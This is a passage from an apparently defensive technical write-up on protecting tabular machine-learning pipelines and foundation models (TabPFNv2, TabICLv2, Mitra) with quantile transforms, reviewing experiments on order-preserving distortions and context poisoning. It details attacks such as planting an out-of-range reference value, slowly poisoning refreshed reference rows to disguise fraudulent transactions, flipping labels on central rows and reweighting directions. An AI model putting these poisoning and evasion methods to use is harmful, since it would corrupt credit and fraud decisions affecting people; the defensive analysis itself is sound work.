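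Average ranks avoid both problems. Every 0 gets the average of ranks 1 to 50, which is 25.5, and every 1 gets 75.5. The rule extends to new rows by averaging the fraction of reference values strictly below the new value and the fraction at or below it, which maps 0 to 0.25 and 1 to 0.75.

For a repeated value between a column's minimum and maximum, scikit-learn interpolates once from each end of the tie and takes the mean, which amounts to an average rank. But it maps any value equal to the stored minimum to 0 and any value equal to the stored maximum to 1, so the 50 zeros and 50 ones keep their values.

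That exception breaks the poisoning bound. Suppose an attacker adds one reference row with the value −1. The zeros are no longer the minimum, so they get the average treatment instead:

| Rule | Zeros before | Zeros after adding −1 | Ones before | Ones after adding −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count F | 0.500 | 0.505 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two fractions | 0.250 | 0.257 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
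| scikit-learn, uniform output | 0 | 0.255 | 1 | 1 |

According to the bound, adding one row to 100 should move no value by more than 0.0099, but under scikit-learn's rule the zeros move by 0.255. In a column of 2,000 values that is 95% zeros, one negative value moves the transformed value of every zero from 0 to about 0.475, roughly 950 times the bound for a column of that size. The same can happen at the top of a column, for example if 40% of customers have the maximum score of 100 and someone plants a 101.

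A defender who uses scikit-learn's QuantileTransformer should reject impossible values, such as negative counts, before fitting. Alternatively, the defender can replace it with code that sorts each reference column once, then uses two binary searches per new value to count exactly how many reference values are below it and how many are at or below it. For 2,000 rows and 20 columns, this requires storing 40,000 numbers.

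Most mistakes in this step can be found by shuffling the reference rows, refitting with subsampling switched off, and transforming the same new rows again. If the output changes, row order is influencing the ranks.

### Set the number of stored quantiles

Interpolation weakens the protection against two-sided distortions, because a value's position between two stored quantiles depends on the gaps between the raw values. If the reference values are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60,000, a new value of 6,000 maps to 0.775. Taking logarithms of the whole column and refitting maps the same value to 0.919, although its rank is unchanged.

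Storing more quantiles reduces how far a strictly increasing distortion can move the output. If both fits use the same rows, a uniform output can move by at most about 0.002 with 1,000 quantiles and about 0.02 with 100. Storing fewer quantiles may be enough for a linear model but could push rows across a tree's threshold. A sensible default is to store as many quantiles as there are reference rows, up to a few thousand. Scikit-learn returns an error if the number of quantiles exceeds the subsample limit, so an engineer who increases the number of quantiles may also have to increase the limit.

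### Choose uniform or normal output

Uniform output is scikit-learn's default. It is also the better starting point for a defence because it keeps the original bounds. For normal output, the number of stored quantiles also determines how far the largest value is from the rest.

With 1,000 stored quantiles, the second-highest corresponds to 998/999, which the inverse normal function maps to 3.09. Any value at or above the highest maps to the clipping limit of about 5.2. After the transform, the highest and second-highest stored quantiles are therefore about 2.1 apart, while the second- and third-highest are only 0.21 apart.

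| Stored quantiles | Normal output for the second-highest | Gap to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.32 | 2.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 2.11 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 1.48 |

When a new value falls between the two largest reference values, the transform interpolates in raw units before mapping to a normal distribution, so the value's size affects the output again. Suppose a column has 1,000 reference values, the two largest being 50 and 60,000. A new value of 6,000 becomes 3.12, or 3.41 if the whole column is log-transformed first.

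With normal output, the transform fails to cancel a change of unit if the column's range becomes very small. The code treats any value within 10⁻⁷ of the stored minimum or maximum, in the column's own units, as equal to it. If someone divides incomes of 20 to 60 by a billion in both the reference and the new rows, the whole column spans less than 10⁻⁷, so every value becomes −5.2 and the column's information is lost.

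This could happen without an attacker. A laboratory that stores wavelengths of visible light in metres has values from about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷. Roughly the lowest third of that range would become −5.2 and the highest third 5.2. Uniform output doesn't have this problem, because the transform then tests for exact equality. A histogram of the transformed training column shows the fault as two tall spikes at the limits.

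### Handle missing, categorical and mostly-zero columns

scikit-learn ignores missing values when fitting and leaves them missing in the output. Many pipelines fill them in beforehand with a code such as −999, which the transform then counts as a genuine low value. If 30% of incomes are missing, the lowest real income moves from 0 to about 0.3. It is safer to transform first, then fill the gaps with a fixed value such as 0.5 and add a column that marks which values were missing.

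The marker column also helps with security. An applicant whose true income would map to 0.05 can leave the field blank and receive 0.5, and without the marker the model cannot distinguish that applicant from someone with a median income. The input check accepts missing values but raises an error for infinite ones, so a single infinite value could stop a whole batch unless the pipeline removes it first.

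Categories have no order for the transform to preserve. If a table codes marital status as 1, 2 and 3, the transform gives each code a position that depends on how common the categories are. Adding many married customers to the reference rows would therefore change the transformed values for single customers too. Categories should bypass the transform, usually as separate yes/no columns.

Yes/no columns should also bypass the transform, at least with normally distributed output. Scikit-learn would map 0 to −5.2 and 1 to 5.2, which are 10.4 apart. The 25th and 75th percentiles of an ordinary column would be only 1.35 apart, so a nearest-neighbour model would depend almost entirely on the yes/no columns.

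Mostly-zero columns are harder because the transform places the smallest positive value far above zero. If 95% of customers have no previous late payments, zero becomes 0 and the smallest positive value becomes about 0.95. A later section examines this jump as a target for evasion. One option is to mark zeros in a separate column and fit the transform on positive values only. This keeps more detail among the positive values, but changing a zero to a small amount still flips the marker.

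Engineers often store such tables in a sparse format, which records only the nonzero entries. Scikit-learn transforms those entries and leaves the zeros at 0. This is correct for uniform output if the column has no negative entries, but with normal output, 0 is the middle of the distribution. In a column with 30% zeros, a positive value at the 40th percentile therefore becomes −0.25, which puts it below the zeros and reverses their original order. Converting the table to a dense format avoids this.

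### Train the model on transformed data

A model trained on raw values doesn't work properly on transformed ones. A linear model that learned to add 0.02 points per thousand euros of income would add 1.2 points for an income of 60, but only 0.02 points if the transform changed that income to 1. A tree that splits at "income above 45" would send every applicant down the same branch. Accuracy on clean data falls immediately, so the mistake is easy to notice if anyone tests the installed system before using it.

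The usual remedy is to put the transform and the model into one scikit-learn Pipeline. During cross-validation, the Pipeline refits the transform on the training part of each split, which also prevents the leak described earlier. At deployment, the engineer saves the transform and the model together.

Tabular foundation models need no new training, but the context rows and the query rows must pass through the same fitted transform. The model's own preprocessing is not a substitute. TabPFNv2 takes in raw and scaled copies of the table as well as a quantile copy, so an extreme value can still reach the model. If the defender transforms the table beforehand, even the "raw" copy contains only values between 0 and 1, and a single planted context row can do little to stretch any scaling inside the model.

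### Freeze the reference

After fitting, the defender saves the quantiles, the software version and the exact snapshot of reference rows. The defender should also log the transform version used for each prediction, which extends Alparslan's traceability requirement to preprocessing. After every software update, the defender can run a small, fixed set of test rows with known outputs to check that the transform still produces the same results.

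New rows must be compared with this frozen reference, not with each other. Suppose the pipeline ranks each batch internally and an attacker adds 5 rows to a batch of 20. By the earlier formula, another row's position can move by up to 5/25, or 0.2. If all five planted incomes are higher than any other in the batch, the applicant who previously had the highest income drops from 1 to 0.8. With a frozen reference, the planted rows would not change the applicant's position.

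Batch ranking is unreliable even when everyone is honest. An applicant with an income of 40 ranks high on a day when most applicants are students and low when most are doctors. Batch ranking also hides attacks that fill a batch. If most network connections in a batch are malicious and unusually long, ranking spreads them evenly from low to high, so many of them look ordinary.

Batch ranking's one advantage is that it cancels a one-sided distortion that a frozen reference can only cap. If a feed switches from thousands of euros to euros, the applicants in a batch keep their order, so their ranks do not change. This benefit rarely justifies the risk, since a range alarm can detect the same error without letting applicants affect each other's ranks.

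Engineers can introduce batch ranking by accident. Scikit-learn's `quantile_transform` function, unlike the `QuantileTransformer` class, refits on the rows it receives. If it receives one row at a time, it returns 0 for every non-missing value, so all customers look identical. A good test is to send the same row through the live system alone and then in a large batch, because the two outputs should match.

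### Schedule the refresh

A frozen reference becomes outdated as incomes rise or a company enters a new market, and more and more values reach the upper limit. The defender can check for this by finding the largest difference between the distribution functions of recent rows and the reference. With 2,000 rows in each group and no real change, that difference exceeds about 0.043 in 5% of comparisons. A check of 20 columns therefore produces about one false alarm on average, so a defender would want to see a difference persist before refreshing the reference.

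Each refresh gives an attacker another chance to add rows. Suppose the reference set holds 2,000 rows, each monthly refresh replaces the oldest 100, and the attacker supplies 20 of each new 100. Suppose also that the attacker's values are all very large and the distribution of the genuine rows doesn't change.

| Refreshes | Planted rows in the reference | Largest possible shift in F | F for the original median |
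|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.450 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.400 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.400 |

The shift stops growing after 20 refreshes because old planted rows leave as new ones arrive. By then, a transaction amount that used to map to 0.95 maps to 0.76 and looks fairly ordinary. Since only the order of the amounts matters, payments of €901 are enough to disguise one of €900.

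Checking each new reference only against the previous one would probably miss the planted rows, since they add about 0.01 per month. The difference from the original reference would reach the 0.043 level after about five refreshes. Real changes in the population would also increase that difference, so someone has to check which sources supplied the new rows.

Limits that move with the data have the same weakness. If the pipeline accepts any value up to 10% above the current maximum, an attacker who plants one such value at each refresh can triple the accepted maximum in 12 refreshes.

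The damage also depends on whether the defender retrains the model. If the defender refits the transform on a new snapshot but keeps the old model, every threshold and weight applies to shifted inputs. Retraining on the same snapshot lets the model adjust to the shift, but it also lets the planted rows influence the model directly. The defender should check the snapshot before updating the transform and model together, and should keep the old pair in case the new one performs badly on a fixed set of trusted test rows.

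Little published research appears to address poisoning of preprocessing, and apparently no attack targets a quantile transform's reference rows. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) cites earlier work on poisoning feature selection, the step that decides which columns a model uses. In image recognition, *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) combines poisoning with attacks on image resizing, which makes the manipulated training data harder to spot. It also warns that manipulation is a concern wherever external data continuously update a model. Refreshed reference rows fit that description, although the image attack uses preprocessing to hide poisoned data and does not change the preprocessing itself.

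In the closest experiment on tables, Nassiri and colleagues filled up to 20% of the context with genuine, correctly labelled rows that lay close to the opposite class, then fitted a standardising scaler on the result. Accuracy did not fall systematically, which is mildly reassuring about attackers who can only choose among real rows. But they did not select rows to distort a column, and they did not separate the scaler's effect from that of the context itself. The refresh figures above are therefore a calculation of what an attacker could do to F, and there is no evidence yet on how often this would change a prediction.

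### Cap each source's share

The first safeguard caps the share of the reference that any one source, such as a loan broker, merchant or sensor, can supply. With a 1% cap, an attacker who controls one source can move F by at most 0.01, however many times the reference is refreshed. In the example above, the attacker could never have more than 20 planted rows in the reference.

The cap has to apply to the whole reference, not only to each refresh. If all other sources contribute o rows in total and the cap is c, the large source can contribute at most c × o / (1 − c) rows. With 1,400 other rows and a cap of 5%, the limit is 73 rows. The choice of rows should be random so that the source cannot influence it.

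If each account counts as a source, an attacker who can open many accounts can get around the cap. A source should therefore be something hard to obtain in large numbers, such as a verified company or a physical device.

A low cap also distorts the reference when a large source is genuine. If a broker supplies 30% of applicants and the cap cuts its share of the reference rows to 5%, F can move by up to 0.25, depending on how much the broker's customers differ from other applicants. That could do more harm than the attack. A reasonable compromise is to cap each established source slightly above its long-term share and to set a much lower cap for new sources.

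### Check raw values before capping them

The second safeguard is an alarm for raw values outside the expected range. It has to run before the transform, because the transform maps both 61 and 60,000 to 1. The scikit-learn documentation for the min–max scaler similarly notes that clipping new values to the training range does not prevent drift between training and test data.

The system can reject a row outright if it breaks a limit from domain knowledge, such as no negative amounts. A value outside the reference range should only raise a flag, since some legitimate values will fall there. With 2,000 reference rows drawn from the same distribution as the new ones, a new value in a given column falls outside the range about once in 1,000 rows, counting both ends. Over 20 columns, up to 2% of legitimate rows could raise a flag, or up to 200 a day for a system that handles 10,000 rows a day.

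Counting flags per column and batch is more practical. In a batch of 1,000 rows, about one value per column should fall outside the range, but nearly all of a column's values would if its unit changed from thousands of euros to euros. If the transform was fitted on a subsample, the limits should come from the full set of reference rows, or genuine large values will keep raising flags. Flagged rows should stay out of the next refresh until someone has reviewed them.

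A range check would probably catch the trigger of 10 standard deviations that Nassiri and colleagues planted, unless the column has such a long tail that it already contains genuine values that large. They also tried adding as little as 0.25 standard deviations, which would usually leave a value within the normal range. Their evasion attack keeps every changed value within the range of the rows under attack, so the check would rarely flag it.

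A range check also does little against coordinated poisoning. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) finds that attackers who add at most 3% to the training data can make each point look normal by coordinating where they place them. Those attacks target the trained model, not the transform, but the attacker who plants payments of €901 has the same advantage. The range alarm mainly catches unit errors and crude attacks, so the cap on sources is still needed to limit slow poisoning with plausible values.

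## Testing with order-preserving distortions

A defender can check the invariance proof in practice by applying a strictly increasing function to the numeric columns, running the model again, and comparing its accuracy with the accuracy on the original table. If the transform works, accuracy should stay the same. Running the same test on a model without the transform shows how much that model depends on the gaps between values, and so how exposed it is to scale-based manipulation.

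Biloš and colleagues ran this test on three tabular foundation models and two comparison models. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on the question, but the largest accuracy losses probably have little to do with scale, because one comparison model lost accuracy when it should not have lost any.

### How to run the test

The test has three steps:

1. Split the table into context (or training) rows and query rows, run the whole pipeline, and save the predictions.
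2. Apply the same function to each numeric column in both sets of rows. Refit the transform on the distorted reference rows and, if the model needs training, retrain it.
3. Compare the transformed inputs before and after the distortion, then the predictions, then the accuracy.

Comparing the transformed inputs is the strictest check and doesn't need a model. If the transform counts reference rows exactly, the two sets should be identical. Software that interpolates between 1,000 stored quantiles may show differences of up to about 0.002. Larger differences suggest a bug or a distortion that was not strictly increasing. Accuracy is the weakest check because it stays the same if a distortion turns five correct predictions into wrong ones and five wrong predictions into correct ones.

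The test also needs a control, ideally a tree-based model refitted on the distorted rows without any transform. Its accuracy should stay the same, apart from the small threshold effect described earlier. If it falls, the distortion has changed the order or merged distinct values, and the test no longer measures dependence on scale.

### The models and their inputs

The three foundation models in the experiment reach similar accuracy but prepare their inputs differently. TabPFNv2 first makes the three copies of the table mentioned earlier, then works cell by cell, comparing rows within each column and then columns within each row. Biloš and colleagues call the copies raw, scaled and quantile-based in one place, but original, rank-normalised and quantile-normalised in another. Under both descriptions, one copy keeps the raw values and at least one depends mainly on their order.

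TabICLv2 passes each column through a small network, compresses each row into a single list of numbers, and only then compares rows. *TabICLv2* (2026) calls this "compression then ICL" (in-context learning). Mitra works cell by cell, like TabPFNv2, but it treats all columns alike and keeps each row's label in a separate slot. According to Biloš and colleagues, Mitra also applies a quantile transform to its inputs.

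The comparison models are XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers. Biloš and colleagues fitted both from scratch on the same distorted context rows that the foundation models received. They did no further preprocessing for the neural network, so its input columns kept their different units.

### The data and the distortions

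The main comparison uses 24 classification datasets with 150 to 2,000 rows each. Four are artificial, including one with random labels, which no model can learn to predict. For each dataset, Biloš and colleagues made five random splits, with 80% of the rows as context and 20% as query rows. They replaced categories with integer codes and filled in missing numbers with the column's median. Both steps create many equal values.

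They applied the three distortions introduced earlier, with settings fixed before they evaluated any model:

- The signed cube root turns 8 into 2, 1,000 into 10 and −8 into −2. It shrinks the gap between 8 and 1,000 from 992 to 8.
- The soft exponential does roughly the opposite and stretches the gaps between large values.
- Rank replacement puts neighbouring values one step apart, whatever the original gap.

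Each model's change in accuracy is averaged over the five splits of each dataset and then over the datasets. The 95% intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the datasets with replacement and recalculates the mean. A wide interval therefore suggests that accuracy fell far more on a few datasets than on the others.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Cube root (pp) | Soft exponential (pp) | Rank replacement (pp) |
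|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 88.2% | −1.1 (−2.5 to +0.1) | −2.2 (−3.7 to −0.8) | −8.0 (−15.1 to −2.4) |
| TabICLv2 | 88.8% | −0.3 (−1.4 to +1.2) | −2.3 (−3.9 to −0.8) | −10.1 (−18.7 to −3.4) |
| Mitra v1.1 | 88.1% | −0.3 (−0.8 to 0.0) | −2.5 (−3.8 to −1.2) | −0.4 (−1.0 to +0.1) |
| XGBoost | 86.3% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | −1.7 (−3.2 to −0.3) | −7.6 (−14.1 to −2.5) |
| Neural network | 85.0% | −4.8 (−8.7 to −1.7) | −4.1 (−5.9 to −2.3) | −4.3 (−8.4 to −1.1) |

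### Smooth distortions do little to foundation models

The cube root greatly changes the gaps between values in a column, but none of the three foundation models lost more than about one point, and none of those losses was significant after correction for multiple tests. The neural network lost 4.8 points. Biloš and colleagues suggest that the foundation models learned to cope with smooth distortions while pretraining on many synthetic tables, whereas a network fitted to one table has to learn this from that table alone.

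*Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026) provides some independent support for this. In its tests, logarithms and square roots changed the scores of TabPFN versions 2 to 3 by less than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper tested these functions as a way to improve scores rather than as an attack, but the model receives a distorted column either way.

This result somewhat weakens the case for using a quantile transform. Against a smooth two-sided distortion, the transform could have prevented an average loss of about one point for TabPFNv2 and almost none for TabICLv2. It could have prevented a much larger loss for the neural network, although standardising the columns might also have prevented some of that loss.

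### The case that distances matter

Rank replacement looks much more dangerous, as Biloš and colleagues predicted. They expected both TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 to do worse because TabPFNv2's vote among similar rows and TabICLv2's nearest averages rely on distances, which ranks erase. TabPFNv2 lost 8.0 points and TabICLv2 lost 10.1, while the neural network fitted to the same rows lost only 4.3. They take this difference as evidence that the two models depend on distances in a way that other flexible models do not. Mitra lost almost nothing, which they attribute to its quantile front end.

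They also ran a statistical test, planned in advance, comparing the two attacks aimed at distances and central rows (rank replacement and hub poisoning) with two they expected to be milder (the cube root and adding mislabelled rows at class centres). The first pair did more damage to TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 (p < 0.001). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test cannot show what caused it.

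### Rank replacement changed more than scale

XGBoost is the problem for this account. It computes no distances between rows, and a strictly increasing function should not affect its performance. It lost 0.0 points under the cube root, as expected, but 7.6 under rank replacement, nearly as much as TabPFNv2.

The same pattern appears in a larger run on 49 datasets with ten splits each. XGBoost's accuracy was 82.8% on the original tables and under the cube root, but 73.7% under rank replacement. The loss of scale therefore does not explain the nine-point drop.

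Biloš and colleagues note that comparing a model with XGBoost removes the part of the damage that any flexible classifier would suffer. On the 24 datasets, that leaves 0.4 points for TabPFNv2 and 2.5 for TabICLv2. The subtraction is rough, since the same damage may affect the models differently. But after rank replacement, TabICLv2 and XGBoost both had an accuracy of 78.7%, so not much of the damage is left to attribute to distances.

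The neural network's results are a poor measure of the damage here. The network received columns in their original units, which can make training harder. Rank replacement put every column on the same range, which may have helped the network and hidden part of the damage. This is an inference, but standardising the network's inputs before every run would easily test it.

### Two possible explanations

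Two details of the procedure could explain XGBoost's loss. Biloš and colleagues broke ties by row number, so equal values received different ranks. They also do not clearly state whether they ranked the context and query rows together. In their general description, every attack alters the context rows. But if they had applied the cube root only to those rows, XGBoost would have learned its thresholds in cube-root units and applied them to raw query values, and its accuracy would have collapsed. It did not, so they must have applied the cube root to both sets, and they probably did the same with rank replacement.

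A yes/no column shows how much the details matter. Suppose there are 80 context rows and 20 query rows, each set half 0s and half 1s. A tree places its threshold halfway between the highest-ranked 0 and the lowest-ranked 1 in the context.

| Ranking method | Context 0s | Context 1s | Threshold | Query 0s | Query 1s | Query rows on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, equal values share a rank | 25.5 | 75.5 | 50.5 | 25.5 | 75.5 | 0 |
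| Together, ties by row number, context rows first | 1–40 | 51–90 | 45.5 | 41–50 | 91–100 | 5 |
| Separately, as plain ranks | 1–40 | 41–80 | 40.5 | 1–10 | 11–20 | 10 |
| Separately, as fractions of each set | 0.01–0.50 | 0.51–1 | 0.51 | 0.05–0.50 | 0.55–1 | 0 |

Ranking the context and query rows together does no harm if equal values share a rank. But if the software breaks ties by row number and lists the context rows first, every query row gets a higher rank than all the context rows with the same value. The query 0s then rank between the context 0s and the context 1s, and a tree treats any that rank above its threshold as 1s. A model that relies on distances has the same difficulty, because a query 0 with rank 48 is closer to the first context 1 than to any context 0.

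If this explanation is right, rank replacement should cause heavy losses in tables with many repeated values and none in tables of distinct measurements. The evidence fits reasonably well. Biloš and colleagues repeated the rank-replacement test on 16 datasets with at least one categorical column each. TabPFNv2 lost 17.2 points (interval 7.1 to 28.9) and TabICLv2 lost 21.0 (10.2 to 34.5), about twice their losses on the main 24 datasets, of which only four have categorical columns.

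Numeric columns can also have many ties. In balance-scale, one of the 24 datasets, each of the four columns has only five values, all equally common. The wide intervals for rank replacement also suggest that a few datasets account for much of the loss. TabPFNv2's interval spans 12.7 points, compared with 3.4 for hub poisoning on the same datasets.

Accuracy should have fallen much further if the context and query rows had been ranked separately, as plain ranks. The query ranks would stop at a quarter of the highest context rank in every column, with or without ties, so every query row would look unusually low throughout. Five of the 24 datasets are handwritten-digit tasks with ten classes, 1,600 context rows and 400 query rows. A 50-point fall in accuracy on each of those five would alone lower the 24-dataset mean by 10.4 points. TabPFNv2's mean fell by only 8.0 points, so separate ranking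 seems an unlikely explanation.

Dividing each rank by the number of rows in its set avoids most of that damage. The remaining errors come from chance differences between the two sets. If the 20 query rows in the example included twelve 0s instead of ten, two of those 0s would cross the threshold. Such differences could add to the losses in columns with ties, but they should do little harm elsewhere.

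The more likely cause is therefore that ties were broken by row number, with the context rows listed first, though nobody has confirmed this. The appendix slightly supports this explanation, because it describes another attack that stacks the context rows above the query rows before altering them.

Rank replacement is itself a rank transform, the defence that this experiment might seem to recommend. If ties caused the losses, an engineer who puts a rank transform with the same tie rule in front of TabICLv2 could lose ten points of accuracy even without an attacker.

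### Mitra's result is hard to fit in

Neither explanation easily accounts for Mitra, which lost only 0.4 points. A quantile transform cannot undo ties broken by row number, because it receives the equal values as distinct numbers and keeps them distinct. It also cannot undo separate ranking if it is fitted on the context rows, because the query rows would still all fall in the lowest quarter. Mitra should have lost several points, at least on the tables with many ties.

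Different code in Mitra's run would explain the result, and some of the code seems to have differed. Biloš and colleagues ported their attacks to Mitra for a separate run on 49 datasets. In that run, Mitra v1.1 lost only 0.1 points to an attack on the directions of low variance, whereas it lost 8.9 to the similar attack in the main comparison. The 24 datasets in the main comparison are among the 49, so a loss of 8.9 on them would lower the average over all 49 by about 4.4 even if Mitra lost nothing on the other 25. At least one attack must therefore exist in two versions. Rank replacement may too, perhaps with a different tie rule.

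Alternatively, Mitra's software may rank the query rows among themselves. That would cancel separate ranking but bring the risks of batch ranking.

The 49-dataset run compares both original releases of Mitra with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights:

| Distortion | Ridge (pp) | Mitra v1 (pp) | Mitra v1.1 (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube root | −2.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Soft exponential | −4.3 | −4.4 | −4.5 |
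| Rank replacement | −4.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Ridge's accuracy losses don't distinguish between the explanations. A linear model loses accuracy whenever a distortion bends a straight relationship, so ridge could have lost four points even if equal values had kept equal ranks.

### What the soft exponential probably did

Mitra lost 2.5 points under the soft exponential on the 24 datasets and about 4.5 on the 49, although the distortion should not have hurt it if it really does have a quantile front end. XGBoost lost 1.7 points on the 24 datasets, and its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 79.6% on the 49, although it should not have lost anything either.

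The most likely reason is that the function merged values that used to be distinct. If the soft exponential grows like eˣ, any input above about 709 gives a result too large for the standard 64-bit format, so 800 and 900 both become infinite, or the same maximum if the software clips them. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, this happens above about 88. Very negative values can merge as well. If the formula subtracts 1 from eˣ, the results for −40 and −50 both round to −1.

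The pattern of losses suggests that the soft exponential merged some distinct values. Biloš and colleagues had to drop one dataset from the larger run because the function made it numerically degenerate, which supports this inference. Merging would also explain why three foundation models and XGBoost, which work in very different ways, all lost between 1.7 and 2.5 points. The invariance proof does not cover functions that merge values, and neither a quantile transform nor a tree could separate those values again.

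Deliberately merging values also lowers accuracy. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* includes equal-frequency binning, which sorts a column into equal-sized groups and treats all values in a group as the same. It lowered the first TabICL's score from 0.831 to 0.811 and TabICLv2's from 0.847 to 0.824. Binning kept the groups in order, so the loss must come from the information it discarded within each group.

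A tester can avoid this problem by counting the distinct values in every column before and after the distortion. If the count falls, the tester should either use a gentler setting for the function or standardise the column first.

### Does Mitra's front end protect it?

There is little evidence for the front end's role. Biloš and colleagues give two explanations for Mitra's resistance to the cube root and rank replacement. In their discussion of the attacks, they credit the front end. In an appendix summary, they credit the combination of features that they say set Mitra apart: the separate label slot, the shared treatment of columns and the lack of any code for a column's position.

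The quantile transform is the more plausible of the two. The other features, which concern where the labels sit and whether column order matters, would not obviously stop a larger number from producing a larger signal inside the model. There is also a precedent in *Fine-tuned In-Context Learning Transformers are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers* (2024), which describes a related model that uses a quantile transform to map every input to a normal distribution, to cope with skewed columns and outliers. The paper treats this as a matter of preference, since the standardised or power-transformed inputs of the first TabPFN seemed to work as well.

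That model applied the same transform to its synthetic pretraining tables and to real data, so real columns have the only form it was trained on. This may matter for anyone who wants to copy the idea, because TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 might behave differently with a transform added after pretraining.

No published experiment seems to have repeated the attacks with Mitra's transform switched off, although this is the obvious test. When Biloš and colleagues disable parts of Mitra, they remove processing layers or whole attention paths. The ablation study in *Mitra* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, covers the kinds of synthetic data used in pretraining. Mitra's resistance could therefore come from the transform, from pretraining, or from a milder version of the attack.

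The tested releases are no longer the newest. AutoGluon, the machine-learning library that distributes Mitra, now also offers mitra-regressor-2, which has its own 2026 paper. A user who wants to rely on built-in protection should test the installed version by taking the cube root of every numeric column in both the context and query rows and checking whether the predicted probabilities change. An exact quantile input transform would leave the probabilities unchanged apart from rounding. Small differences could come from interpolation, but large ones would mean that the model still receives information about the sizes of the values.

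### Adding a quantile copy is not enough

TabPFNv2 receives both quantile-based values and the raw values. A distortion that leaves the quantile-based values unchanged still alters the raw ones, and the predictions can depend on those. To make the predictions invariant to such distortions, the transform has to replace the original values everywhere.

The measured losses are consistent with this but do not prove it. If ties caused most of TabPFNv2's 8.0-point loss under rank replacement, they also damaged the extra quantile copy, so the loss would not show that the copy failed. The cube root is a cleaner test. TabPFNv2 lost 1.1 points under it, more than TabICLv2 or Mitra, though the interval for that loss just includes zero.

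Newer versions of TabPFN may not have the extra copy. TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, documents a setting that controls how the model reshapes numeric columns and whether it keeps the original features. TabPFN-3.5 normally combines eight estimators, each with its own prepared version of the table, and in the documented default none of them changes the numeric distributions. A defender who turns on a quantile option should also check that the original features have been removed.

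### A cleaner version of the experiment

Biloš and colleagues list robust quantile transforms among the defences that someone could evaluate with their method. A follow-up could reuse most of their setup with a few changes:

- Rank the context and query rows together and give equal values the same average rank.
- Save each distorted table once and run every model on the same file.
- Discard any distortion under which XGBoost's accuracy changes noticeably.
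- Run TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 with and without a quantile transform that replaces their whole input, and run Mitra with its own transform on and off.

If the transform is exact, the proof guarantees that order-preserving distortions won't change the defended models' predictions, so any change would mean the code has a bug. Tests are still needed to measure how much the transform reduces accuracy on undistorted tables, and how much accuracy the undefended models lose under distortion once ties are handled properly. If undefended TabICLv2 then loses 2.5 points or less, two-sided distortion is a minor threat to it, and protection against extreme values is a better reason to use the transform.

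### Flipped labels on central rows

Hub poisoning and SVD burial, the two attacks that lowered Mitra's accuracy in an earlier example, do not work through scale. Biloš and colleagues found that both did clear damage to every model:

| Model | Hub poisoning (pp) | SVD burial (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | −3.7 (−5.5 to −2.1) | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.6) |
| TabICLv2 | −3.3 (−4.8 to −1.9) | −5.0 (−8.7 to −2.0) |
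| Mitra v1.1 | −2.8 (−4.0 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−14.7 to −4.0) |
| XGBoost | −4.8 (−6.1 to −3.4) | −11.1 (−16.3 to −6.3) |
| Neural network | −2.8 (−4.0 to −1.6) | −10.2 (−17.6 to −4.7) |

Hub poisoning flips the labels of the most central 15% of the context rows. With 1,600 context rows, the attacker must flip 240 labels, which requires extensive write access.

The neural network lost less than TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, so the authors argue that models which vote among similar rows are especially sensitive to false labels on central rows. But XGBoost, which does not vote this way, lost more than any of the foundation models. In the larger run it lost 4.6 points, compared with 2.6 for TabPFNv2. False labels on 15% of the rows may harm any model that learns from them.

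A per-column transform does not use labels, so it cannot repair this, but it may change which rows are central. In an income column with a long right tail, the transform spreads out the crowded low incomes and pulls the highest ones closer, so a row in the middle of the low incomes may end up with fewer near neighbours. An attacker who chose rows by raw distance might then miss some of the best targets, but one who knows about the transform can apply it before choosing rows. Biloš and colleagues propose a different defence against this attack, which would give less weight to context rows that are close to many others.

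Three other attacks on the context did less harm. Adding noisy rows, adding mislabelled rows at the centre of a class, and flipping labels near the boundary between classes each lowered the foundation models' scores by at most 1.7 points.

### Reweighted directions across columns

A more detailed part of the appendix supports the joint reweighting, one of the two descriptions of SVD burial mentioned earlier. The attacker stacks the context and query rows into one table, divides the quarter of directions with the most variation by 10, multiplies the rest by 10, and converts the result back into ordinary columns. This shrinks the patterns that dominated the table and amplifies minor variation.

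A small example shows why ranks offer no protection. Suppose a table has two columns that usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies much more than their difference. The attack divides the sum by 10 and multiplies the difference by 10.

| Row | Original values | Sum, difference | After the attack | New values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 0.4, 20 | 10.2, −9.8 |
| B | 5, 5 | 10, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

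In the first column, row A was below row B and is now above it. A quantile transform fitted to the altered table would preserve the new order and pass it on to the model. If Mitra's front end works this way, its loss of 8.9 points is to be expected.

TabPFNv2's three copies of the table did not prevent a large loss either: it lost 8.3 points, although XGBoost and the neural network lost more. Biloš and colleagues argue that the copies should weaken the attack, because the directions that dominate the raw table differ from those that dominate the model's combined input.

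The average losses are misleadingly high for ordinary business tables. Much of the damage comes from the handwritten-digit datasets, which have many related columns. On one of them, TabPFNv2's accuracy fell from 96% to 54%. Without the digit datasets, its average loss drops from 8.3 to 3.5 points and TabICLv2's from 5.0 to 3.0. On the 16 datasets with categorical columns, the losses were only 0.2 points for TabPFNv2 and 1.0 for TabICLv2.

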